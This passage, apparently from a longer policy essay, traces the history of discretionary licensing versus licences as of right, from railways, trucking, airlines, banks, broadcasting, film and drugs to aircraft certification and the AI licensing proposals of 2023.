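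His better evidence is what people believed at the time. Most thought railways would earn their money by carrying passengers between big cities, so they wanted "direct lines" that bypassed the towns in between. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, but in 1843 passengers travelled only about 14 miles on average. Peel admired direct lines, and the board recommended one, the Trent Valley Railway. In 1852 John Hawkshaw, one of the few engineers who had understood local traffic early, told his colleagues that government planners would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines". None of the leading engineers present seems to have disagreed.

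The board was also badly equipped to plan a network. It had no railway engineers and could compare only the schemes that promoters brought to it. Casson's design depends on knowing where people would live and travel in 1914, which nobody in 1845 could have known. A stronger board might have refused some obvious duplicates, but it would probably have made the same mistake as the investors and imposed it on the whole country.

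### The French alternative

Howick thought that Parliament and the board were both trying to decide two questions at once: where a line should go and who should profit from it. He argued that no tribunal could resist the pressure when its decision on a route also gave one company £1 million or more. He proposed that officials choose the route first, as in France, and then invite companies to bid. The contract would go to whoever offered the public the best fares and service.

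Peel replied that surveying every route would halt all the schemes under way, and that officials would still depend on local people with a stake in the outcome for information. Howick himself conceded that France had fallen far behind. In 1850 France had fewer than 2,000 miles of railway, while Britain had about 6,000.

The sociologist Frank Dobbin compared the two countries with the United States in *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994). In France, state engineers planned a network that radiated from Paris. Under a law of 1842, the public authorities generally provided the land and built the roadbed, while private companies laid the track and ran the trains under fixed-term concessions. French officials expected disorder if the state did not coordinate private promoters. British governments tried to protect each entrepreneur's freedom. Americans distrusted central power and left most early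 decisions to states and towns.

Dobbin argues that these political traditions explain the policies better than efficiency does, because all three countries industrialised under very different rules. His comparison suggests that railways required neither planning nor free entry. It can't show which policy was cheaper, since the countries also differed in wealth and geography. Despite competitive bidding, six large companies controlled most of the French network by the end of the 1850s, each with its own region.

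### Bribery in Wisconsin and free entry in New York

American legislatures chartered the first railroads by special act and often gave them public money or land. In 1856 Congress gave Wisconsin a large area of federal land to pass on to railroad companies. The state legislature awarded part of it to the La Crosse and Milwaukee Railroad, whose president was Byron Kilbourn.

Two years later a legislative committee reported that the company had set aside bonds for 13 senators and 59 members of the assembly, a majority in each house, and $50,000 of bonds for the governor, Coles Bashford. The report named the recipients. The company soon failed and most of the bonds became nearly worthless. The state had only one grant for each route and somebody had to choose who got it, so a general incorporation law would not have removed the temptation to bribe, but Howick's auction might have helped.

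New York had meanwhile opened railroad building to anyone who met published conditions. Under its general railroad act of 1850, any group of 25 or more people could form a company by filing articles that described the route. The company needed capital of at least $10,000 a mile, and investors first had to subscribe $1,000 a mile and pay in a tenth of that. The act capped ordinary passenger fares at three cents a mile.

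The act also dealt with landowners who refused to sell, the problem that sent British promoters to Parliament. A company could apply to a court, which appointed commissioners to value the land. New York therefore gave the power of compulsory purchase to a whole class of companies. Legislators no longer had to vote on each line, but landowners lost the chance to persuade them that a line was unnecessary. Companies did not have to show that the public needed another railroad until New York brought back that requirement in 1892.

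### The Granger laws and "Munn v. Illinois"

Even with free entry, some farmers had only one railroad available to them. Sending grain a short distance from a town with one line could cost more than sending it much further from a city with several. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control railroad rates, known as the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' association. The historian George Miller showed in *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971), however, that merchants in towns that had lost trade did much of the campaigning.

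Legislators first tried to write railroad rates into the statutes themselves. In 1874, Wisconsin and Iowa set maximum rates for classes of railroad and types of freight, which left officials little to decide. But costs and traffic changed faster than legislatures could amend the rates. The railroads said that the laws frightened off investors, though the financial panic of 1873 had already made money scarce. Wisconsin repealed its rates in 1876 and Iowa in 1878. Illinois had instead assigned a commission to draw up maximum rates, which it could revise, and this system lasted.

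The leading constitutional case concerned grain warehouses. An Illinois law of 1871 limited the charge for storing grain to two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. It applied only in cities of at least 100,000 people, and Chicago was the only one. Owners also needed a licence from a local court and had to give a $10,000 bond, much like the licence as of right for the ferry. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen large grain warehouses and agreed their prices each year. Two of the owners, Munn and Scott, were operating without a licence and charging more than the law allowed, and the state prosecuted them.

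In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control over it. He added that voters should remove legislators who abused this power. Justice Field objected in dissent that this reasoning would let a legislature fix the price of almost anything. The Court applied the principle to railroads in related cases decided the same day.

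### "Reasonable and just"

In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which applied to all railroads in interstate trade rather than to named companies. It required railroads to publish their rates and forbade secret rebates to favoured customers. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had five members, no more than three from one party.

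The act required all charges to be "reasonable and just", a phrase that later became standard as "just and reasonable". Suppose that carrying a ton of wheat costs a railroad $1 in fuel and wages. The railroad also has to pay for its track, stations and interest on its debts. It will go bankrupt if every customer pays only the direct cost, so it must charge more than $1 for the wheat. How much more depends on how much of the fixed costs farmers should bear, rather than mine owners or passengers. The act gave no formula for this, so the answer depended on who had the power to decide.

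Other parts of the act worked the same way. The act barred railroads from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, but only under "substantially similar" circumstances, and the Commission could allow exceptions. The act passes the first of the five tests for a general law because it addressed a class, but it does much worse on published criteria. Hayek would have objected that no general rule can determine a fair price, and the experience of the Granger states partly supports him. Davis would have been more satisfied, since the Commission published reasoned decisions that shippers and railroads could use to predict later ones.

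At first judges held most of this discretion, because the Commission needed a court to enforce its orders. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could condemn an existing rate but could not set a new one. Congress gave the Commission the power to set new rates in 1906.

Historians still argue about whom the act served. Gabriel Kolko claimed in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad managers wanted federal control to end their price wars. That may be true of some of them, but the act prohibited the pooling agreements that managers had used for the same purpose.

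### Inspection, couplers and accidents

British inspectors could delay the opening of an unsafe new line, but for decades they could do little more than advise once trains were running. They repeatedly recommended the block system, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track, and brakes that work automatically if a train breaks apart. Many companies adopted these measures, but others delayed because of the cost.

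On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, which had no automatic brakes and rolled back into the next train. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months Parliament let the Board of Trade order every passenger line to adopt the block system and automatic brakes. Inspectors had identified both remedies long before, but adoption was delayed because they lacked the power to require them.

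In 1889 the death rate among railway workers in the United States was more than twice the British rate, according to figures collected by the historian Mark Aldrich. Inspection explains only part of the difference, because American lines were also more lightly built and carried more freight over longer distances.

Coupling cars was one of the most dangerous railroad jobs. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin. If he was slow, he could lose his fingers or be crushed. Inventors had produced automatic couplers by the 1870s, but railroads constantly exchanged cars, and an automatic coupler did little good when the next car had a link and pin. A company that bought them early therefore paid the full cost and got little benefit until the others followed.

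The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 solved this problem by giving every interstate railroad the same deadline. It required couplers that locked on impact and that men could release without going between the cars, and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train. The deadline was 1898, and the Commission extended it to 1900. The Commission's accident reports show a large improvement:

| Year to June | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Employees killed, all causes |
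|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | about 430 | about 11,300 | about 2,700 |
| 1901 | about 200 | about 2,800 | about 2,700 |

Railroads employed about a fifth more people in 1901, so the risk per worker from coupling fell faster than these numbers did. Total deaths barely changed, so it is unlikely that railroad work had simply become safer in general. Some companies would have fitted the new couplers without the law, but the common deadline made it worthwhile for all of them.

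*America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, Frazier's policy brief for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, uses this history to argue that America succeeds when it tries a technology first and regulates proven harms later. Frazier credits the 1893 act's success to its narrow target, and the accident figures support him. By contrast, he blames the Commission's "subsequent expansion" into rates for decades of confusion and industry influence. But Congress created the Commission to deal with rates in 1887, six years before the safety act, although the Commission gained the power to set them later.

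Frazier's wider argument also leaves out some of the harm. Automatic couplers existed for about twenty years before Congress required them, and thousands of brakemen were hurt in each of the last few of those years. Governments also helped get railroads built, rather than simply watching private companies build first. Dobbin describes American states and towns competing to finance railroads, and Wisconsin's legislators were giving away public land. Frazier advocates lighter regulation of AI, and his account of the couplers is more reliable than the national tradition he infers from them.

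### The "red flag" rules

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows that a general law can still be bad. It covered every vehicle powered by anything other than animals on a public road, including steam. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and drivers who broke the rules could be fined up to £10.

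*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law-review note that draws lessons for AI, cites the debates of 1865, when Parliament had real dangers from steam traction engines in mind. The engines could weigh 14 tons, they frightened horses, and people had died. One MP described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. Another, Acton Ayrton, replied that slow engines would obstruct traffic for longer, and that ten miles an hour might suit London better than two.

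The note also says that horse-carriage and railway companies lobbied for the restrictions. They had an obvious motive, but the note's source for the lobbying is a 2015 newspaper column. An act of 1861 had already set speed limits of ten miles an hour on open roads and five in towns, so the later limits were not the world's first numerical ones. Parliament had reviewed the 1861 limits and tightened them.

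By the 1890s the same rules applied to a one-ton motor car. The act named nobody, published its terms and left disputes to the courts, so it passes every test that *Munn*'s "public interest" or a "reasonable" rate might fail. Hayek would have judged it as he did the ban on phosphorus matches, by weighing its benefits against its burdens. The benefits were plausible for heavy engines but very small for light cars.

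The act can explain only part of Britain's late start in car making, though critics often blame it. Parliament freed light vehicles from most of the rules in 1896, only ten years after Karl Benz patented his petrol car. The loss before 1886 is harder to measure, because engineers had little reason to design a light steam carriage that nobody could legally drive faster than walking pace. The act gave no official the power to exempt such a carriage, so engineers had to wait for Parliament to change the law for everybody.

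## The return of discretionary licences in the twentieth century

By 1914 Americans could form a company, publish a newspaper or, with enough capital, open a national bank without persuading anyone that the public needed it. Over the next fifty years legislatures began requiring case-by-case permission for new railway lines, truck routes, airlines, banks, radio stations and medicines. Some of these laws were meant to prevent waste or bankruptcies, and others responded to deaths. The results varied widely, mostly because officials had to answer very different questions.

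### Railways and the test of need

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to deal with railroad charges, but the ICC had no power over who built a railroad until the Transportation Act of 1920. Under that act, a railroad could not build or extend an interstate line until the ICC had certified that the "present or future public convenience and necessity" required it. A railroad also needed a certificate to abandon a line.

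The argument for such certificates is strongest where most costs are fixed. Suppose a line to a farming town costs $1 million a year in track and interest, however few trains run, and the town's freight brings in $1.5 million after the cost of running the trains. One railroad makes $500,000 a year. If a rival builds a parallel line and takes half the traffic, each loses $250,000 a year, and both may neglect the track to save money. The British railway mania had shown that investors often fail to foresee such losses. A regulator who refuses the second line prevents the waste but leaves the town with a single railroad, so somebody then has to control its rates.

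States applied the same test to businesses with a much weaker case for it. In 1925 Oklahoma began requiring a certificate, which officials could refuse, from anyone who wanted to make ice for sale. A man named Liebmann started building an ice plant in Oklahoma City without one, and an established firm, New State Ice, sued to stop him. The Supreme Court sided with Liebmann in 1932 because it considered ice an ordinary business. Justice Brandeis dissented, defending the law as an experiment and making the now famous remark that a state may serve as a laboratory.

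### Trucks and airlines

Trucks were taking freight from the railroads by the early 1930s, and the railroads wanted Congress to regulate trucking. Under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, a trucking firm that could prove it was already operating on 1 June of that year received a certificate for the same service. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and its competitors, including the railroads, could object. According to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, the Interstate Commerce Commission usually refused a contested application if an existing carrier said it was willing to do the work.

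The fixed-cost argument hardly applies to trucks, since the public pays for the road and a trucker who finds no business on one route can switch to another. The certificates themselves created waste. Each listed the permitted routes and goods, so a firm allowed to carry tiles from one city to another might have to drive back empty.

Court decisions in the 1950s made it possible to measure how requiring certificates affected trucking rates. The act exempted unprocessed farm products, and judges ruled that the exemption covered dressed poultry. The Department of Agriculture compared rates before and after the rulings and found that truckers charged about a third less to carry poultry once they no longer needed certificates.

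Congress extended the system to airlines in 1938. Several airlines had lost large sums, and Congress wanted a dependable air mail service. The regulator, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), controlled routes and fares. Sixteen trunk carriers, which flew the main routes, received certificates for the services they already ran.

The CAB never admitted another trunk carrier. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that between 1950 and 1974 the CAB had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none. It did license some small airlines for local routes. Mergers meanwhile reduced the sixteen trunk carriers to ten. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between New York and Los Angeles at a low fare. The CAB took no action for more than six years, then dismissed the application because its information was out of date.

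The CAB did not regulate airlines that flew only within one state, so their fares can be compared with those it controlled. In 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and $41.67 to fly the 399 miles from Boston to Washington. California has better flying weather and its route was unusually busy, but the subcommittee thought such differences explained little of the gap. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that domestic fares under the CAB were as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would have been without regulation.

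Because the CAB fixed fares, airlines competed by adding flights, and many seats flew empty. Passengers' fares therefore covered the cost of empty seats as well as airline profits. The industry could still point to its growth, which Jordan puts at 12.7 per cent a year from 1946 to 1974, while the economy grew by 3.5 per cent a year after inflation. Much of the industry's growth came from jet aircraft, which would have arrived without the CAB.

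### Opening the routes again

Congress began by shifting the burden of proof for certificates rather than abolishing them at once. The CAB had previously asked whether the public convenience required a new service. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, it asked only whether the service was consistent with the public convenience, and objectors had to prove that it was not. Congress phased out the CAB's control of routes and fares over the next few years and closed the agency at the end of 1984. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 shifted the burden of proof in trucking in much the same way.

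The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 dealt mainly with prices. It let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with shippers and drop unprofitable lines more easily. The Interstate Commerce Commission could still limit a rate if the shipper had no real alternative.

| Industry | Entry afterwards | Prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | New carriers such as People Express; many soon failed or merged | About 22 per cent lower than under continued regulation, by Morrison and Winston's estimate |
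| Trucking | About 18,000 licensed carriers in 1980, more than 40,000 in 1990 | Full-truckload rates fell about 25 per cent in real terms, 1977–82 |
| Railways | Large railroads fell from about 40 to 7; many short lines opened | Average real rates fell more than 40 per cent by the early 2000s |

The trucking figure covers a period that included a recession, which would have pushed rates down anyway. The railway figure overstates the effect of the Staggers Act because railroads came to carry more coal and other bulk goods over long distances, which costs less per ton-mile. Real railway rates also began to rise again after 2004, and some shippers served by only one railroad still complain that they pay too much. But prices and service improved on the whole when newcomers arrived, whereas they should have worsened if newcomers had threatened the public with ruinous competition.

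While the ICC refused most newcomers to trucking, operating certificates sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Within a few years after 1980 they were worth almost nothing, and truckers who had bought them shortly before then lost their money. The earlier price is probably the best single measure of what the old licences were worth to the firms that held them.

### Banks after 1933

About 9,000 American banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933. The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance. It also banned interest on current accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap interest on savings, as Shughart notes in *A Public Choice Perspective of the Banking Act of 1933*. In 1935 Congress required the regulator, before insuring a new bank, to consider the bank's capital, management and earnings prospects, and the "convenience and needs of the community".

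Deposit insurance gave the government a financial reason to be selective about who opened a bank, which it had not had under free banking. If a careless banker failed, the insurance fund now had to repay his depositors. This justifies checking a bank's capital and managers. It does less to justify asking whether a town already has enough banks, unless competition itself makes banks fail, and evidence from small towns in the national banking era suggests that it sometimes does.

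In *Entry in commercial banking* (1965), Peltzman estimated that the new controls had cut the rate of bank formation by at least half. The raw rate fell by a similar proportion, from about 1.7 per cent of existing banks a year between 1921 and 1935, leaving out the chaotic years 1933 and 1934, to about 0.7 per cent a year between 1936 and 1962. Linda and Franklin Edwards objected in 1974 that Peltzman had treated bank profits as independent of entry, although restricting entry raises profits. They thought he had overstated the effect but agreed that it was large.

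Peltzman believed that Congress had restricted entry to prevent another banking collapse. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets* quotes him on this but adds that the restrictions had not ended bank failures or unsound practices. Far fewer banks failed after 1935 than before, but deposit insurance, which stopped most runs, is at least as likely an explanation as the entry tests.

In November 1961 James Saxon became Comptroller of the Currency. He was much more willing to grant charters than his predecessors, and the number of new banks jumped even though the statute had not changed. The number fell before he left in 1966, then rose again from 1968. An applicant's chances therefore depended on who was Comptroller as well as on the proposed bank.

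### Bank charters in 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) still charters national banks. It considers whether the organisers know banking law, have competent managers and enough capital, and can reasonably expect to run a safe and profitable bank. It says it does not aim to protect existing banks from healthy competition. But under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, most applicants must also assess the community's banking needs, and the OCC may excuse weakness on one factor because of strength on another. Meeting these public criteria does not guarantee a charter.

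Existing banks get an easier route to approval. If a holding company whose main bank is in good standing sponsors a new full-service bank, preliminary approval follows automatically after a set period unless the OCC intervenes. Other applicants have to wait for a decision. Preliminary approval lapses if the bank has not raised its capital within 12 months, or has not opened within 18 months and that deadline has not been extended.

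The following totals come from the yearly figures in the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026):

| Period | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 813 | 695 |
| 2000–10 | 460 | 352 |
| 2011–24 | 48 | 25 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to 5 August | 22 | 14 |

The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, is only partly right to blame the drought on regulators who, he says, told applicants they "need not apply" (OCC (2026)). Low interest rates after the financial crisis made new banks unprofitable, and the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation. The recovery looks more like a response to officials' attitudes. A lawyer quoted in *Nonbanks dominate 2025 bank charter application surge* (Lawson and Mangulabnan (2025)) said that nonbank companies had been "completely unwelcome"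 under the previous administration. Most of the OCC's applications in 2025 were for national trust charters, which generally don't let a company take deposits or lend, according to Banking Dive (2026). A law of July 2025 had made these charters more valuable by giving their holders a way to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to stay worth a dollar.

One applicant, the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial, belonged partly to the president's family. Donald Trump and his sons founded it in 2024, and it applied for a trust charter in January 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Gould, a Trump appointee, to delay the review because of the conflict of interest, and he refused (Varona, 2026, *OCC Won't Delay Trump Family-Tied Co. Bank Charter Review*). A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) then asked Gould for any messages between the OCC and the White House about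 the application. It cited reports that a company linked to the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty.

Gould's office conditionally approved the trust charter on 14 August. An entity affiliated with Trump and members of his family owns 38 per cent of the new trust company, according to ABC News' *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status in unprecedented move* (2026). A White House spokeswoman said there was no conflict because his children manage his assets in a trust. Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint* reports that three indirect investors had promised not to seek board seats or influence management, and that Eric Trump signed one of the promises. World Liberty was still waiting for final approval in October (Mother Jones' *Why Trump's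 crypto business wants to become a bank* (2026)).

No public evidence so far proves favouritism. The OCC had already approved Ripple, Paxos and several other crypto companies, so World Liberty may have been treated like any similar applicant. But *Why the OCC's Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026), published before the decision, pointed out that the president could dismiss Gould for refusing. The OCC had enough discretion to refuse, so outsiders can't tell whether Gould approved the company on its merits. There would have been much less reason for suspicion if the law had entitled every qualified applicant to a licence.

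Existing banks have also gone to court. On 2 October the Independent Community Bankers of America sued the OCC, arguing that the law does not allow a national bank that neither takes deposits nor acts as a trustee. According to the complaint, as reported in Mondaq's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters*, the OCC has approved 21 trust charters at least conditionally under the present administration, 13 or more of them for crypto companies. The association complains that its members bear regulatory costs that their new competitors escape. It may be right about the statute, but it is also trying to use the law to restrict new competitors, as railroads did when trucks appeared.

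### Radio and newspapers under one constitution

The case for licensing was stronger for radio than for trucking, because two stations on the same frequency in the same city interfere with each other. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse licences or hold stations to their assigned frequencies, and about 200 new stations soon added to the interference. The Radio Act of 1927 set up a commission to award licences of up to three years according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a test that Congress adapted from railway and utility law. The act forbade censorship, but the commission had to judge whether renewing a licence would serve the public, and it did so partly by reviewing what the station had broadcast.

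Jay Near published the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters and abused Jews in nearly every issue. A Minnesota judge closed it under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes relied on Blackstone's rule against previous restraints and said the officials could sue Near for libel afterwards. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

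Five months later the radio commission refused to renew the licence of KGEF, a church station in Los Angeles. Its minister, Robert Shuler, had behaved much as Near had, using the station to attack city officials, Jews and Catholics, but unlike Near he needed a licence. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932, saying it was neither censorship nor previous restraint because Shuler could still say what he liked elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

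The Court went further for print in *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938). An ordinance in Griffin, Georgia, required the city manager's written permission to hand out literature of any kind. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, distributed religious tracts without asking, and a city court sentenced her to fifty days in jail when she did not pay a $50 fine. The Supreme Court held the ordinance void on its face, so it did not matter that she had never applied. Hughes recalled Milton's campaign against the licensing of the English press.

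The US Supreme Court later allowed stricter rules for broadcasters than for newspapers, on the grounds that frequencies were scarce. In 1969 it upheld a rule that made broadcasters give airtime to people they had attacked, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked that reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Land, paper and labour are scarce too, he wrote, and nobody concludes that a government commission should hand them out. He blamed the interference of the 1920s on the lack of property rights in frequencies. If the law defined those rights, the government could sell frequencies to the highest bidders, and owners could trade them or settle interference disputes as neighbours settle disputes over land. Coase accepted that somebody must first define the rights,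 which is harder for radio waves than for fields. Auctions would also favour rich bidders over bidders such as a local church. When he presented the idea to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had taken over radio licensing in 1934, a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. Congress authorised the first auctions of frequencies, mainly for mobile services, in 1993.

Coase's proposal would have removed a means of pressuring broadcasters. On 15 September 1972 President Nixon's recording system taped him saying that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owner had television licences to renew. Groups that included Nixon supporters soon challenged the renewals of the company's two Florida stations. The tape proves that Nixon wanted the licences to cause the paper trouble, but not that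 he organised the challenges. The newspaper, which needed no licence, went on reporting. The FCC eventually renewed both licences, but Katharine Graham, the paper's publisher, put the legal costs at more than $1 million.

An FCC chairman can put pressure on broadcasters without taking action against a licence. In September 2025 Brendan Carr said that broadcasters could deal with remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week.

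### What a censor must prove

The law treated films as something between newspapers and radio. The Supreme Court gave films constitutional protection in 1952, but several states still required a licence before a cinema could show a film. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore exhibitor, deliberately showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state convicted him, although it admitted that it would have approved the film.

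In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court overturned his conviction. It did not forbid film licensing, but it required safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- Until a court has ruled, any ban may only preserve the existing position, and only for the shortest time a sound decision allows.
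- The court must decide promptly.

Maryland had failed on nearly every point. An exhibitor had to bring the appeal himself, and the statute did not require a quick ruling. In an earlier case the first court decision had taken four months, by which time most cinemas would have booked another film.

The House of Commons complained in 1695 that inspectors could hold up imported books indefinitely. *Freedman* addressed much the same problem by shifting the burden of proof, as Congress later did for airlines and trucks. Maryland rewrote its statute after *Freedman* and kept its censors until 1981. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago did not need to follow the *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold large events in its parks, because officials were not judging what anyone planned to say.

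### Drugs before and after thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No rule prohibited selling untested medicines, so the government seized the remaining bottles on the ground that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not. Damages could not help the dead, and many patients had no way of knowing what they were swallowing.

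Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. They filed an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could begin selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

The Merrell company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, found the safety evidence thin and sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly, and began asking about reports of nerve damage. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It injured around 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA traced 17 cases in the United States, some of them from samples that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

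The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval, so the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. They also gave the agency control over human trials and required manufacturers to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked. Thalidomide had failed on safety, which the 1938 act already covered, so the effectiveness requirement went well beyond the problem that led Congress to pass the amendments.

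Peltzman, who had earlier studied banks, published the best-known attack on this requirement in 1973. Companies had introduced an average of about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier years to predict how many they would have introduced without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He then used later sales of drugs to estimate what patients had lost, reasoning that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn it doesn't work. He found little sign that the amendments had kept useless drugs off the market, and put their net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

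McGuire, Nelson and Spavins objected in 1975 that sales are a poor guide to what a drug does for patients, because patients cannot easily judge this themselves and rely on doctors who may be slow to learn. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 seems to strengthen their objection. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective, and many of those had sold for decades.

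Innovation also slowed in Britain, which did not adopt the American rule. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, they roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. That is a serious increase, though smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

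In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter questions the 1962 dividing line by showing that FDA scientists were already asking in the 1950s whether drugs worked, since they could hardly call a toxic drug safe without knowing its benefits. Comparing the years before and after 1962 therefore compares a partly strict system with a stricter one. Carpenter attributes the FDA's behaviour to its officials' desire to keep a reputation for expertise and for protecting patients, rather than to capture by industry or simple public spirit. That reputation gave them power over companies many times richer than the agency.

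Concern for reputation can also make officials too cautious, as fear of blame did with the licensers of books. In the late 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to patients dying while they waited for new drugs, and the FDA sped up its reviews of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines for its reviews.

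Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before those deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, and they found a similar pattern after correcting it. A film censor who runs out of time can leave the decision to a jury, but a hurried drug review may miss dangers that are then discovered only when patients take the drug.

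### Aircraft certification

The federal government has certified aircraft since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which manufacturers and airlines supported because crashes frightened customers. Today a manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve each new design, and each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Under the statute, the FAA "shall issue" a certificate for a design that meets the standards, and it does not consider whether the public needs another airliner.

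Many of the standards are physical tests. The wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for at least three seconds. A full load of passengers must be able to leave a large airliner within 90 seconds in the dark, with half the exits blocked. When a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Its engineers exercise judgement in doing so, but their judgement is about how the machine behaves.

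Airlines needed both kinds of licence, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two. Congress abolished the CAB's test of need and kept the FAA's test of safety. Fares fell, and the rate of fatal accidents continued its long decline. The test of need seems to have done little for safety, although its defenders had warned that competition would tempt airlines to cut corners on safety.

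Drug approval and aircraft certification have advantages that the CAB and the radio commission lacked. The regulator examines a defined product, such as a drug for a stated use or an aircraft design, and the manufacturer needs approval for important changes. Clinical trials and load tests can predict much of the harm a product might cause, whereas no test could show the CAB how many airlines the country needed. The agencies also employ people who can interpret the results and notice what is missing, as Kelsey did.

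These advantages can weaken. A statute lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees, because it could never hire enough engineers to do it all. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down on a reading from a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, and it did not tell the FAA everything it knew about the software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The product was defined and tests existed, but the tests rested on a wrong assumption about pilots, and the people best placed to notice worked for Boeing. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work but kept the delegation.

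## AI licensing proposals and the first AI statutes, 2023–2026

Drug approval and aircraft certification became the usual models for people who wanted to license AI. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would check that developers met safety standards and could revoke their licences. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

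Established firms had asked for government control before. Aircraft makers did so to reassure customers, and railroads to limit competition from truckers. Altman's request was consistent with either motive.

### The proposals of 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published a short framework in September 2023. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, its staff would have to obey strong conflict-of-interest rules, and people harmed by AI could sue.

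These conditions resemble those of a licence as of right. But the framework did not explain how good a testing programme had to be, or whether a company with all four programmes was entitled to its licence. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill that he and Hawley introduced two years later left out the licence.

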